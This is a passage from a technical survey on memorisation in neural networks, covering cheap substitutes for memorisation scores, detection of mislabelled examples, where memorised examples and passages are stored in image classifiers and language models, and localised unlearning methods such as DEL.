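Garg and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because scores that are never negative tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would reach about 0.75. The highest-scoring images are more persuasive evidence. In CIFAR-100, 36 of the top 60 were copies of the same picture with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby", which Feldman and Zhang's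 scores had missed. But in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, dark clothes with little contrast also scored high, although dark clothes are not unusual.

Some theory supports input curvature as a score, but it guarantees little about single examples. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) tests its theorem by grouping examples with similar memorisation scores and plotting the highest curvature in each group. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when image generators began to copy training images, the copied images had higher curvature than the rest. Once copying was widespread, an image's curvature no longer predicted how often the model reproduced it, though the average curvature over the dataset still tracked how much the model as a whole was memorising.

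All of these scores require measurements recorded during training. For a finished model, one option is holdout retraining, which fine-tunes the model briefly on new data and measures how much its prediction for each old example shifts. Another is influence functions, which use the final weights to estimate the effect of removing an example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that these estimates get worse in deep networks.

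*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) used rank correlation to compare several of these substitutes with the full memorisation score. Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the examples in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranks are the right comparison because each substitute has its own scale, as *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out.

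| Score | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 (size) | Rank correlation, CIFAR-100 (size) | Extra time, as a share of one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (C-proxy) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 17% and 8% |
| Cumulative accuracy | 0.71 | 0.89 | 17% and 7% |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% and 3% |
| Input curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% and 243% |

By the same timings, the full memorisation score took as long as roughly 950 retrainings on CIFAR-10 and 3,300 on CIFAR-100. Confidence is the obvious choice. Input curvature takes roughly two to two and a half times as long as retraining, so for a single removal request, retraining the model without the forget set would be quicker. Zhao and Triantafillou also used the faster scores to divide forget sets into groups before removal, with results about as good as with the full score and sometimes better.

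### Finding wrong labels

Mislabelled examples offer the clearest test of a score, because researchers can corrupt some labels themselves and check whether the score finds those examples. They usually report the AUC, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong labels caught against the share of correct labels wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank correct examples as more suspicious than mislabelled ones.

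In their 2023 paper on where networks store memorised examples, Maini and colleagues compared three ways to score examples on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Counting the neurons they had to switch off before the network changed its answer gave an AUC of 0.89. Learning time gave 0.87 and forgetting time 0.93. Counting neurons works on a finished network but requires a separate search for each example.

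"Forgetting time" here means second-split forgetting, which is different from counting forgetting events. To measure it, one trains the network on half of the training data until it gets every example right, then continues training on the other half alone. An example's forgetting time is the epoch after which the network always gets it wrong. This scores only the first half, so scoring the whole dataset means repeating the process with the halves swapped. Together, the two passes take about as much compute as two ordinary training runs.

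The 2022 paper by Maini and colleagues includes a wider comparison with the same share of wrong labels:

| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Cumulative accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cumulative confidence | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Forgetting events | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Learning and second-split forgetting combined | 0.96 | 0.93 |

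Learning time does much worse here than in the 2023 comparison, so the results depend a good deal on exactly how one measures it. Forgetting events do worst, probably because of the blind spot described above. This seems to conflict with Toneva and colleagues, who gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and found that the most forgotten images were mislabelled. The difference may be partly because they rank examples the network never learns as the most forgotten.

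How well a score works also depends on how many labels are wrong. Garg and colleagues found that the AUC of input curvature on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.97 with 1% of the labels wrong to 0.93 with 10%. But some scores still work well when many labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues randomised a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels and flagged the quarter of the examples with the lowest confidence or cumulative accuracy. Over 95% of the flagged examples were corrupted.

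A high AUC can still mean many false alarms when wrong labels are rare. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and a score flags 85% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.93. It would flag 4,250 wrong labels and 6,750 correct ones, so deleting every flagged example would remove more correctly labelled examples than mislabelled ones.

### Telling a mistake from a rare case

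It matters which correct examples a score flags. Jiang and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest C-scores from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose at first because most of the removed images were mislabelled. After about 10,000 removals it started to fall, because the images being removed were now rare but correct. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labelling errors, removing the lowest scorers was no better than removing images at random.

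Second-split forgetting does better at this. Suppose the first half of the data contains an ordinary photograph of a fox labelled "chair". The second half contains many similar foxes with the right label, and training on them soon changes the prediction back to "fox". A rare but correct photograph, such as a fox curled up with only its back showing, has few similar photographs in the second half, so little in the new data contradicts its label and the network forgets it slowly. Common but complex examples have many similar examples with the same label in both halves, so the network mostly remembers them.

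Experiments by Maini and colleagues in 2022 support this. When CIFAR-10 contained added wrong labels, removing the images that the network forgot first improved its accuracy on new images, while removing those it learned last did little better than random removal. Without added errors, removing the quickly forgotten images did less harm than random removal. The method also worked on film reviews, where ten of the first sentences that a language model forgot were all mislabelled, including one that called a piece brilliant but was labelled negative.

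This method has two problems. If the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is too small in the second stage, the network can learn the new data without forgetting the old. Images that contradict a shortcut also look mislabelled. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. These images, like the pictures of cows on beaches, are correctly labelled and worth keeping.

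Prediction depth is another way to separate the cases. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, take a network's internal representation of an example after each layer, find the 30 training examples with the most similar representations, and record their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this label matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it in every later layer. Difficult examples have greater prediction depths than easy ones.

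A single depth measurement doesn't distinguish between different kinds of difficulty. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data, and compared an example's average depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was left out. A mislabelled example tends to settle in an early layer when left out, because it clearly resembles a different class from its label, but in a late layer when the network is trained on the wrong label. A member of a rare subgroup tends to settle late in both cases. However, the method also puts correctly labelled birds against a blue sky in the same category as mislabelled examples, because they look like aeroplanes.

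The most direct approach is to measure whether memorising the example helps with anything else. Feldman and Zhang could do this without extra training, because they could use the same models to compare how often each test image is classified correctly with and without a given image in the training set.

If a memorised training example improves accuracy on a test example, that is good evidence that it is worth keeping, but finding no improvement is little evidence that it should be removed. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on a test image. About 400,000 training images have memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, so fewer than one in 200 of them had a clear effect on any test image. The test set has only 50,000 images, too few to include images similar to every rare training example, so a person has to inspect the remaining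 memorised images.

### Scoring text in language models

The usual method for language models is the extraction test. The tester gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it exactly, typically for 32 tokens after a 32-token opening. The test requires the training text and one short generation per passage, but no retraining.

The test is strict, because a single different token counts as a failure. When Eichin and colleagues repeated it on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, 10–20% failed. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software caused these failures, because the model still predicted nearly all individual tokens correctly.

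A bigger problem is that the test does not distinguish hard text from repeated text. The many copies of a software licence all change the weights in the same direction, so the model learns the licence much as it learns any common pattern. One must therefore count the copies as well. Eichin and colleagues keep the division between recited passages, which have more than five copies, and recollected passages, which have five or fewer, but they exclude code and repetitive text.

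They compared 32 passages of each kind with 64 that had similar numbers of copies but failed the test. At various points in Pythia's training, they measured how closely the update from a passage lined up with the direction that would lower the loss on that passage. In the 1-billion-weight model, the cosine similarity was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for those that failed the test. Updates from other text tended to undo the learning of recited passages, which may be why these need so many repetitions. Such updates mostly didn't affect recollected passages, which in this way were somewhat like the mislabelled example in the toy case, which had a weight that no other example used.

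Eichin and colleagues then used these measurements to predict which passages the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the loss on a passage alone predicted the outcome with 84.4% accuracy. Adding the new measurements raised this to 90.6%, and by step 40,000 the combination reached 96.1%. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, accuracy at step 10,000 was 77.3% with the loss alone and 88.3% with the combination.

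These results are promising, but the test was small. With 128 passages, the improvement from 84.4% to 90.6% is eight more correct predictions. Half of the passages were memorised, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. If only one passage in 100 were memorised, a predictor that was right 96% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised passages would produce about four false alarms for every memorised passage it correctly identified. Computing the measurements for a whole training set is also currently infeasible.

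The ordinary memorisation score applies again when a language model is fine-tuned to classify text. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) estimates this score from measurements taken before the first epoch ends. This takes about two-thirds of an epoch, compared with 100 epochs to train 100 comparison models.

### Matching the score to the job

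For most purposes, the C-proxy is the sensible place to start if the network's confidence was saved during training. It follows the full memorisation score closely and takes little compute. It should not be the only basis for deleting examples, because it ranks rare, correct examples alongside mistakes. Input curvature is worth computing mainly to find duplicates with conflicting labels, and it works best for this without weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small.

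| Job | Score | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure memorisation accurately | Memorisation score | Thousands of models | Low scores for duplicates |
| Sort a dataset or forget set by memorisation | C-proxy | A fraction of one training run | Common examples that need complex features |
| Score examples when nobody recorded the training run | Holdout retraining | A short fine-tuning run | Weaker match with the memorisation score |
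| Find random wrong labels | Learning time combined with second-split forgetting | About two training runs | Correct examples that contradict a shortcut |
| Find duplicates with conflicting labels | Input curvature | About two to two and a half training runs | Unusual but correct examples |
| Tell misleading examples from ambiguous ones | Prediction depth, in and out of the training set | Hundreds of models | Correct examples that look like another category |
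| Decide whether a memorised example is useful | Influence on test examples | No extra training after the memorisation score | Rare cases missing from the test set |
| Find text that a language model recites | Extraction test and a count of copies | One short generation per passage, plus a search of the training data | Predictable text and near-exact continuations |

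## Where memorised examples are stored in a trained network

Once a score has identified the memorised examples, localisation finds the layers, neurons or weight directions that carry what the network learned from them. Each layer of a network computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. If memorised content were in only one or two layers, one could reset those and leave the rest unchanged. Early work on image classifiers suggested that memorised content was in the last few layers. Later tests found it spread across most of the network, and in language models the lower layers, nearest the input, often matter most.

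### The case for the last layers

Baldock and colleagues concluded that early layers generalise and later layers memorise. They trained a VGG16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels, then looked up each image's nearest neighbours after every layer, as they do to measure prediction depth. In the earlier layers, the mislabelled images tended to have neighbours from their true class. They moved towards the images that shared their wrong label only in the later layers. During training, the network also first gave these images their true labels and learned the wrong ones later.

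Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes after each layer. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels shuffled, then analysed the mislabelled images grouped by true label and, separately, by wrong label. Even after the network had memorised the wrong labels, its early layers still grouped the images by true label. Groups based on the wrong labels appeared abruptly in the last few layers, where the true groups became harder to separate. The early layers' gradients stayed large until well after the network had memorised the wrong labels, so these layers had not simply stopped learning.

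These measurements show where a wrong label becomes detectable, which may not be where the network stores it. A small effect in an early layer could grow as it passes through the network and become detectable only near the end.

Stephenson and colleagues therefore also changed the fully trained network by returning one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch, which researchers call rewinding. Rewinding the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns) brought accuracy on new images to more than 90% of its highest value during training. The three layers after it kept their final weights. This result is the best evidence that late layers memorise, but accuracy could recover even if other layers still held traces of the wrong labels.

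### Resetting one layer at a time

Maini and colleagues (2023) ran a similar rewinding test, but looked at its effect on the mislabelled images themselves. They trained several networks on data with 10% of the labels wrong and saved the weights after each of the 50 epochs, so that they could rewind any layer to any epoch.

On CIFAR-10, the networks learned most of the wrong labels in the training data only after epoch 30. Rewinding the final layers to an earlier epoch had little effect on those labels, though it should have erased most of them if the final layers stored them. Other layers mattered more, depending on the network and the data. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the third group of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. These layers also mattered for the correctly labelled images, so resetting them would make the network worse at classifying those images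 too.

This seems to contradict the results of Stephenson and colleagues, who also rewound single layers. But their network classified images into 100 classes instead of ten, and they trained it for up to 1,000 epochs. Either difference might change where a network stores memorised examples, and neither experiment isolates their effects.

Rewinding also has a weakness, because layers learn at different speeds. A layer that has almost stopped changing by epoch 20 will seem unimportant when rewound to that point, whatever it stores. Maini and colleagues therefore tried a harsher test, in which they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only.

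For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the new layer had never trained on them. The rest of the network must have held enough information to reproduce the labels, so the original layer was redundant for memorisation.

The test is conclusive only when the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found one of the many solutions that fit the correctly labelled images but lose the wrong labels. The second happened with the fifth layer of a network trained on MNIST. At one point during retraining, the network gave more than 70% of the mislabelled digits their wrong labels, but by the end it did so for fewer than 10%. The earlier peak shows that the other layers held most of what was needed to reproduce the wrong labels, although the final figure alone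 would suggest that the fifth layer stored them.

A layer that appears redundant can still store information about a memorised example. If two layers each carried enough information to reproduce a wrong label, the network would still produce that label after either layer was reset alone, so both would appear redundant. Only resetting them together would remove the label.

Atypical images with correct labels were even harder to localise than mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues selected images with a C-score below 0.5, meaning that networks not trained on them misclassify them more than half the time. They then reset each layer in turn and retrained it on the typical images alone. Whichever layer they reset, accuracy on the atypical images reached 100% at some point during retraining. For mislabelled images, a couple of layers had at least appeared to matter. An unusual picture of a bird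 still shares some features with other birds, so the network may have less need for a separate mechanism to handle it. This is discouraging for privacy, because a photograph that someone wants removed is more likely to be unusual and correctly labelled than mislabelled.

### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Having failed to tie memorisation to particular layers, Maini and colleagues looked for it in individual neurons, the units within a layer that each produce one number. (In convolutional layers they treated a whole channel, which is one pattern detector applied across the image, as a neuron.) They searched for the neurons that mattered most to one example and least to all the others:

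$$(l, j)^* = \arg\max_{l,\,j} \left[ \nabla_{\theta_l} \left( \ell(\bar{F}(x_i), y_i) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell(\bar{F}(x_k), y_k) \right) \right]_j$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $x_i$ is the chosen image with label $y_i$, and the sum is the average loss over the training data, estimated from a random batch. The formula selects the neuron $j$ in layer $l$ whose change would most raise the loss on the chosen image while keeping the average loss low. $\bar{F}$ is the network's output averaged over five copies of the image with random noise added. Tiny, meaningless changes can fool an image classifier, and without the noise the search might rely on them.

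The search is greedy, taking the best single step each time without planning ahead. It sets the selected neuron's output to zero, recalculates and selects another, repeating until the network's prediction changes. Maini and colleagues did this for 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-9, averaging over 30 runs for each.

Changing the network's answer for a mislabelled image required switching off 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training data was on average 10% higher after switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image than after doing so for a correctly labelled one. For both kinds of image, the neurons were spread similarly across many layers.

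Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons are responsible for memorising each example. The low count of 5.1 neurons may reflect how fragile a wrong answer is as well as how compactly the network stores it. In the toy case with 100 examples, the shared weight predicts almost the right answer for the mislabelled example, and one private weight overrides it. Anything that weakens the override restores the right answer. A correctly labelled image usually has many features that support its label and no strong competing answer, so more of the network has to fail before the answer changes.

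### The right answer underneath the wrong one

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found this kind of rival answer inside small language models. They trained a four-layer transformer to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the training problems. For example, 3012 + 2473 was labelled 7143 instead of 5485. By about step 4,000, the model correctly answered nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although it had never trained on their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers after step 5,000.

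Du and colleagues then examined the finished model with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the numbers in an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. They focused on the first digit of the sum and found that the model was still working out the real sum and then replacing it. One layer before the end, the model had the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

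In another task, an eight-layer model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Normally the model has to identify the mentor first. When Du and colleagues erased the detectable traces of the mentor's identity from a middle layer, the model became worse at producing correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the wrong answers it had memorised, even though it could in principle produce a memorised answer without identifying the mentor.

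A memorised answer may appear only in the late layers and yet depend on calculations throughout the network, which helps explain the evidence for late layers. Removing the answer cleanly is harder because some of the weights it depends on are also used for general reasoning. Du and colleagues found no simple table that matched inputs to wrong answers. In the addition model, the usual activity patterns of neurons in the higher layers had shifted slightly to accommodate the exceptions.

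### Wrong labels in text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether the late-layer view holds for text. They fine-tuned four language models with 12 layers each on 12 classification tasks, such as judging film reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, after giving 15% of the training examples wrong labels. They then compared four ways to find the layers involved:

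- retraining layers on correctly labelled examples, much as Maini and colleagues did;
- swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels;
- measuring which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels;
- training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a layer's output whether an example is mislabelled.

The methods were checked by restricting learning on the mislabelled task to two known layers. Retraining and swapping almost always identified those layers. Gradients and probes ranked one of them first only a little more than 60% of the time. This check favours retraining and swapping, because it confines memorisation to whole layers and these methods replace whole layers.

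In the ordinary models, changing a single layer usually made the model drop its wrong answer for fewer than 15% of the mislabelled examples. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, they had to change seven to ten of the 12 layers to undo the memorisation completely.

Early layers mattered more than late ones overall. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the mislabelled examples from drifting towards their wrong class in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. The drift began in the first layers and built up gradually, so replacing later layers was often too late to stop it.

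The better a model handled new examples of a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorisation, which may partly reconcile these results with the work on images. Early layers mattered most for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and later layers mattered more for sorting texts by topic. It seems that a model that has learned a task well applies what it has learned first and makes exceptions afterwards, while a model that has learned it poorly has less general processing to do before the exceptions.

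### Finding the neurons behind a memorised passage

Verbatim memorisation is a different problem because the model has to produce a long series of words instead of one wrong label. Claims about where a language model stores a passage are also harder to check, because nobody knows the true location. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks to deal with this.

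The injection benchmark tests whether a localisation method can find neurons in which information was deliberately stored. It uses sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, a small set of neurons is picked at random, and only the weights attached to them are trained until the model has memorised the sentence. The method's score is the share of these neurons it finds.

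The deletion benchmark uses passages that the models memorised during their original training, including poems, software licences and mailing addresses. It tests a method by switching off the neurons the method selects and measuring how many of a passage's words the model still predicts correctly. A good method should make the model forget that passage but not the other memorised ones.

The results below are for a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. Each method could select 0.5% of the neurons in each layer it covered. In the injection benchmark, the planted sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons.

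| Method | How it ranks neurons | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns an almost on-or-off switch for each neuron, keeping on only those the passage needs | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | The same, but with settings between on and off | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | Measures how much each neuron adds to its layer's output | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
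| Integrated gradients | Adds up the gradients as the neurons' activity rises from zero to its actual level | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | Switches off one neuron at a time and measures the loss | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | None | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five methods did far better than chance, but none was both thorough and precise. Hard Concrete removed the most, but accuracy on other passages fell by about one point for every five points it fell on the target. With integrated gradients the ratio was one to 14, but the model still remembered most of the target. Zero-out did poorly even though it tests every neuron directly, so the effect of switching off one neuron evidently does not predict the effect of switching off many together.

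The other passages that were damaged tended to resemble the target. In GPT2-XL, an older language model, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may be failing to find the neurons specific to each passage, or there may be none to find because the model uses the same neurons for related text. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, but better methods would help with removal only in the first case.

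They also compared switching off neurons spread over 47 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading them out erased more of the target passage than using any single layer except the bottom one, where switching off neurons also did a lot of damage to other memorised passages.

These benchmarks cover only feed-forward neurons, which transform the numbers representing each word separately. Transformers also have attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Chang and colleagues left out attention heads because earlier work had treated the feed-forward neurons as the model's memory.

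### Lower layers and a single attention head

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found that attention also matters for memorisation. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers, and compared 442 paragraphs that it recited exactly with about 12,400 that it did not. The recited paragraphs produced smaller gradients overall, as expected for text the model already predicts well, but those gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers.

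They then tested whether the weights with the largest gradients were really involved in reciting. For a memorised paragraph $x^M$ and a group of other paragraphs $x^N$, they adjusted the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-L(x^M; \theta) + D_{KL}\big((x^N; \theta),\, (x^N; \theta_0)\big)$$

The first term raises the loss $L$ on the memorised paragraph. The second penalises any change from the original model's predictions for the other paragraphs, where $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights. Adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorised text than adjusting all of them, and did less harm to the other paragraphs. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. Even with the largest-gradient weights, Stoehr and colleagues found it hard to leave the other paragraphs unchanged.

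An attention head in layer 1 stood out. It paid most attention to the rarest words in a paragraph, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and word frequency. Rare words also strongly influenced what the model recited. In one newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email" with a random one made the model go wrong 45 tokens (words or word-pieces) earlier, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the part it had to recite. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. If so, the head helps the model recognise the paragraph, and the text itself could be stored elsewhere.

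In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin and colleagues extended this to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights by measuring training updates separately for each layer. Every part of the model contributed, but memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where a passage's own updates also reduced its loss most. In the 1-billion-weight model, the lowest four layers were also where updates from other text did most to undo the learning of recited passages.

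Eichin and colleagues ranked a language model's weights by how much they had helped it memorise 64 passages, set the top ones to zero and checked whether the model could still recite the passages. In the 1-billion-weight model, changing fewer than 20,000 weights was enough to stop it reciting the passages. That is 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings (the input layer that turns words into numbers). Small interventions like this changed the loss on passages the model had not memorised by less than 0.1. They found settings that worked in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Weights in the embeddings also ranked highly, but setting them to zero damaged the model's general ability as fast as its memory of the passages.

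Most of the changed weights were in the attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was nearly enough to stop the model from reproducing the memorised passages. With one head in the lowest layer disabled, the model reproduced only six of the 64 passages, although its loss on other text rose by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion weights or more, perhaps because larger models have several components that perform the same function.

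Such a small change removes a lot, but this is weaker evidence about where the text is stored than it seems. The 64 passages had little in common, and one attention head affected almost all of them. That is easier to explain if the head does something that reciting in general requires, such as recognising a familiar opening, than if it stores every passage. Eichin and colleagues also chose the weights using the same passages they tested on, and they say the effects on the model's other predictions remain unclear.

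### Why the answers differ

Studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of memorisation. A classifier that memorises a wrong label has to override an answer it can often work out correctly, and it can do that in its late layers. A language model that recites a passage has to recognise the opening and then produce dozens of words in order, so early layers have an obvious role. Facts are a third kind, and Dankers and Titov list studies that place them in the lower, middle and final layers of language models.

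Where memorised examples are stored also depends on the model. Maini and colleagues found that different layers were important in different image classifiers. The single attention head that was nearly enough in smaller Pythia models had no equivalent in the larger ones. When Dankers and Titov repeated some of their tests on a model with 24 layers instead of 12, the middle layers became more important than the late ones. The largest language model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, so a particular layer or head may not play the same role in a much larger one.

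The most fundamental reason is that changing a weight can change an answer even if that weight does not store the information. In the toy case, the private weight of −1.97 stores the wrong label. Setting it to zero removes the label and corrects the answer. Raising the shared weight from 0.97 to 2.5 also corrects the answer, by changing the prediction from −1 to +0.53, but the private weight still stores the wrong label, and moving the shared weight back would restore the mistake. Testing only the answer therefore cannot show whether the label was removed.

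In real networks, there are many more ways to change an answer without removing the information that produced it. Dankers and Titov cite an earlier finding that editing could change a fact in a language model just as successfully in layers where localisation methods had not placed it. They warn that a local edit may leave memorised information in place even when it changes the output. This may be harmless for a fact about a city, but it is more worrying for someone's personal information.

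## Removing the influence of a known set of examples

Sometimes there is an exact list of the examples to remove, such as the records of patients who have withdrawn their consent or a batch of labels that turned out to be wrong. The task is then to make the network behave like the retrained model, for less than the cost of retraining. Most methods use one of four simple procedures:

- Fine-tuning trains the network further on the retain set alone, so that what it learned from the forget set fades.
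- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. This easily ruins the network, so a version called NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time.
- Relabelling gives the forget-set examples random labels and trains the network on those.
- Resetting replaces some of the weights with fresh starting values and retrains them on the retain set.

Each procedure can change all of the weights or only some. Changing fewer weights should do less collateral damage, provided they are the right ones. The search for the few neurons behind each answer, described in the previous section, is a poor way to find those weights, although part of it is worth keeping.

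### Deletion by Example Localization

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, compared several ways to choose the weights and combined the parts that worked into a method called Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). It works like this:

1. For each weight $\theta_j$, compute the gradient $g_j$ of the loss on the forget set $S$, and multiply the two. The size of the product is the weight's score, $s_j = |\theta_j \cdot g_j(S)|$.
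2. For each channel (one pattern detector, with all its weights), average the $h$ highest scores.
3. Rank the channels of the whole network and select from the top until they contain a chosen share of the weights, called the budget.
4. Reset the selected weights to fresh starting values.
5. Fine-tune these weights and the final classifying layer on the retain set, and leave the rest unchanged.

The product in step 1 estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. In the toy case with 100 examples, the prediction for the mislabelled example is the sum of the shared weight and a private weight, so its gradient is the same size for both and does not distinguish them. After training, the shared weight is 0.97 and the private one is −1.97, so multiplying by the weight gives the private one about twice the score.

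Step 2 favours channels with a few very important weights. If $h$ is 2, a channel whose four weights score 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0 gets 0.8, while a channel whose four weights all score 0.5 gets 0.5, although its weights have a higher total.

### Why flipping the prediction is not enough

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues first tried simpler ways to choose the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used half the images from two of the ten classes as the forget set. Then they reset and fine-tuned different parts of the network.

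Resetting the last layers preserved accuracy on new images but removed too little of the forget set's influence, unless the reset covered almost the whole network. This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that memorised labels survive a reset of the last layers. Resetting the first layers removed much more but often reduced accuracy on new images. Resetting only the individual weights with the largest gradients on the forget set removed about as much as resetting the first layers, with a smaller loss of accuracy. SalUn (saliency unlearning), a method by Fan and colleagues, uses the same selection rule but normally combines it with relabelling.

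They also adapted Maini and colleagues' greedy neuron search, running it on each forget-set image and pooling the channels it found. Together, these channels held up to 16% of the network's weights. After the researchers reset and fine-tuned these channels, the network's accuracy on the forget set was still 13 percentage points higher than the retrained model's.

A search that stops when the model's answer changes finds the weights that most easily change that answer when altered. It leaves other weights that the example helped to shape as they were, and fine-tuning can probably use them to restore the answer.

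The critical channels did matter, however. When Torkzadehmahani and colleagues relabelled the forget set instead of resetting the channels, the gap shrank to 1.8 points. But on SVHN, the set of photographed house numbers, the search selected only 1% of a vision transformer's weights, and relabelling left a gap of nearly 21 points.

DEL keeps two features of the neuron search, multiplying each weight by its gradient and selecting whole channels, but it scores all the weights at once and lets the user set the budget. The table shows what each feature contributes at a budget of 15%. The figures are percentage points above or below the retrained model.

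| Selection | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by gradient | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Individual weights, by weight × gradient | −15.1 | −11.6 |
| Whole channels, by gradient | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Whole channels, by weight × gradient (DEL) | −1.6 | −4.4 |

Neither scoring by weight × gradient nor choosing whole channels helps on its own. Choosing individual weights by weight × gradient wrecks the network. Choosing them by size alone does about the same damage, so the weight × gradient score probably picks out weights that matter for everything. Choosing whole channels by gradient alone removes too little of the forget set's influence. Choosing whole channels by weight × gradient comes closest to the retrained model on the forget set, but it loses more accuracy on new images than choosing either weights or channels by gradient alone.

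### Results at a 30% budget

With twice the budget, DEL does better in both respects. The next table uses the same forget set and again gives the difference from the retrained model in percentage points.

| Method | Share of weights it may change | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | +5.6 | +1.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 100% | +4.4 | −4.6 |
| Relabelling | 100% | +1.6 | −4.3 |
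| Fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero (L1-sparse) | 100% | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| First layers, relabelling | 25% | −1.3 | −5.9 |
| Critical neurons, relabelling | 16% | +1.8 | −4.9 |
| SalUn | 30% | +2.8 | −4.6 |
| DEL | 30% | −0.4 | −2.2 |

DEL matches the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set most closely, and it is the least damaging of the methods that change only some weights. Its lead over L1-sparse is small, and each result averages only three runs. The retrained models were trained for 20 epochs and the original for 50, which may be why fine-tuning appears to beat retraining on new images.

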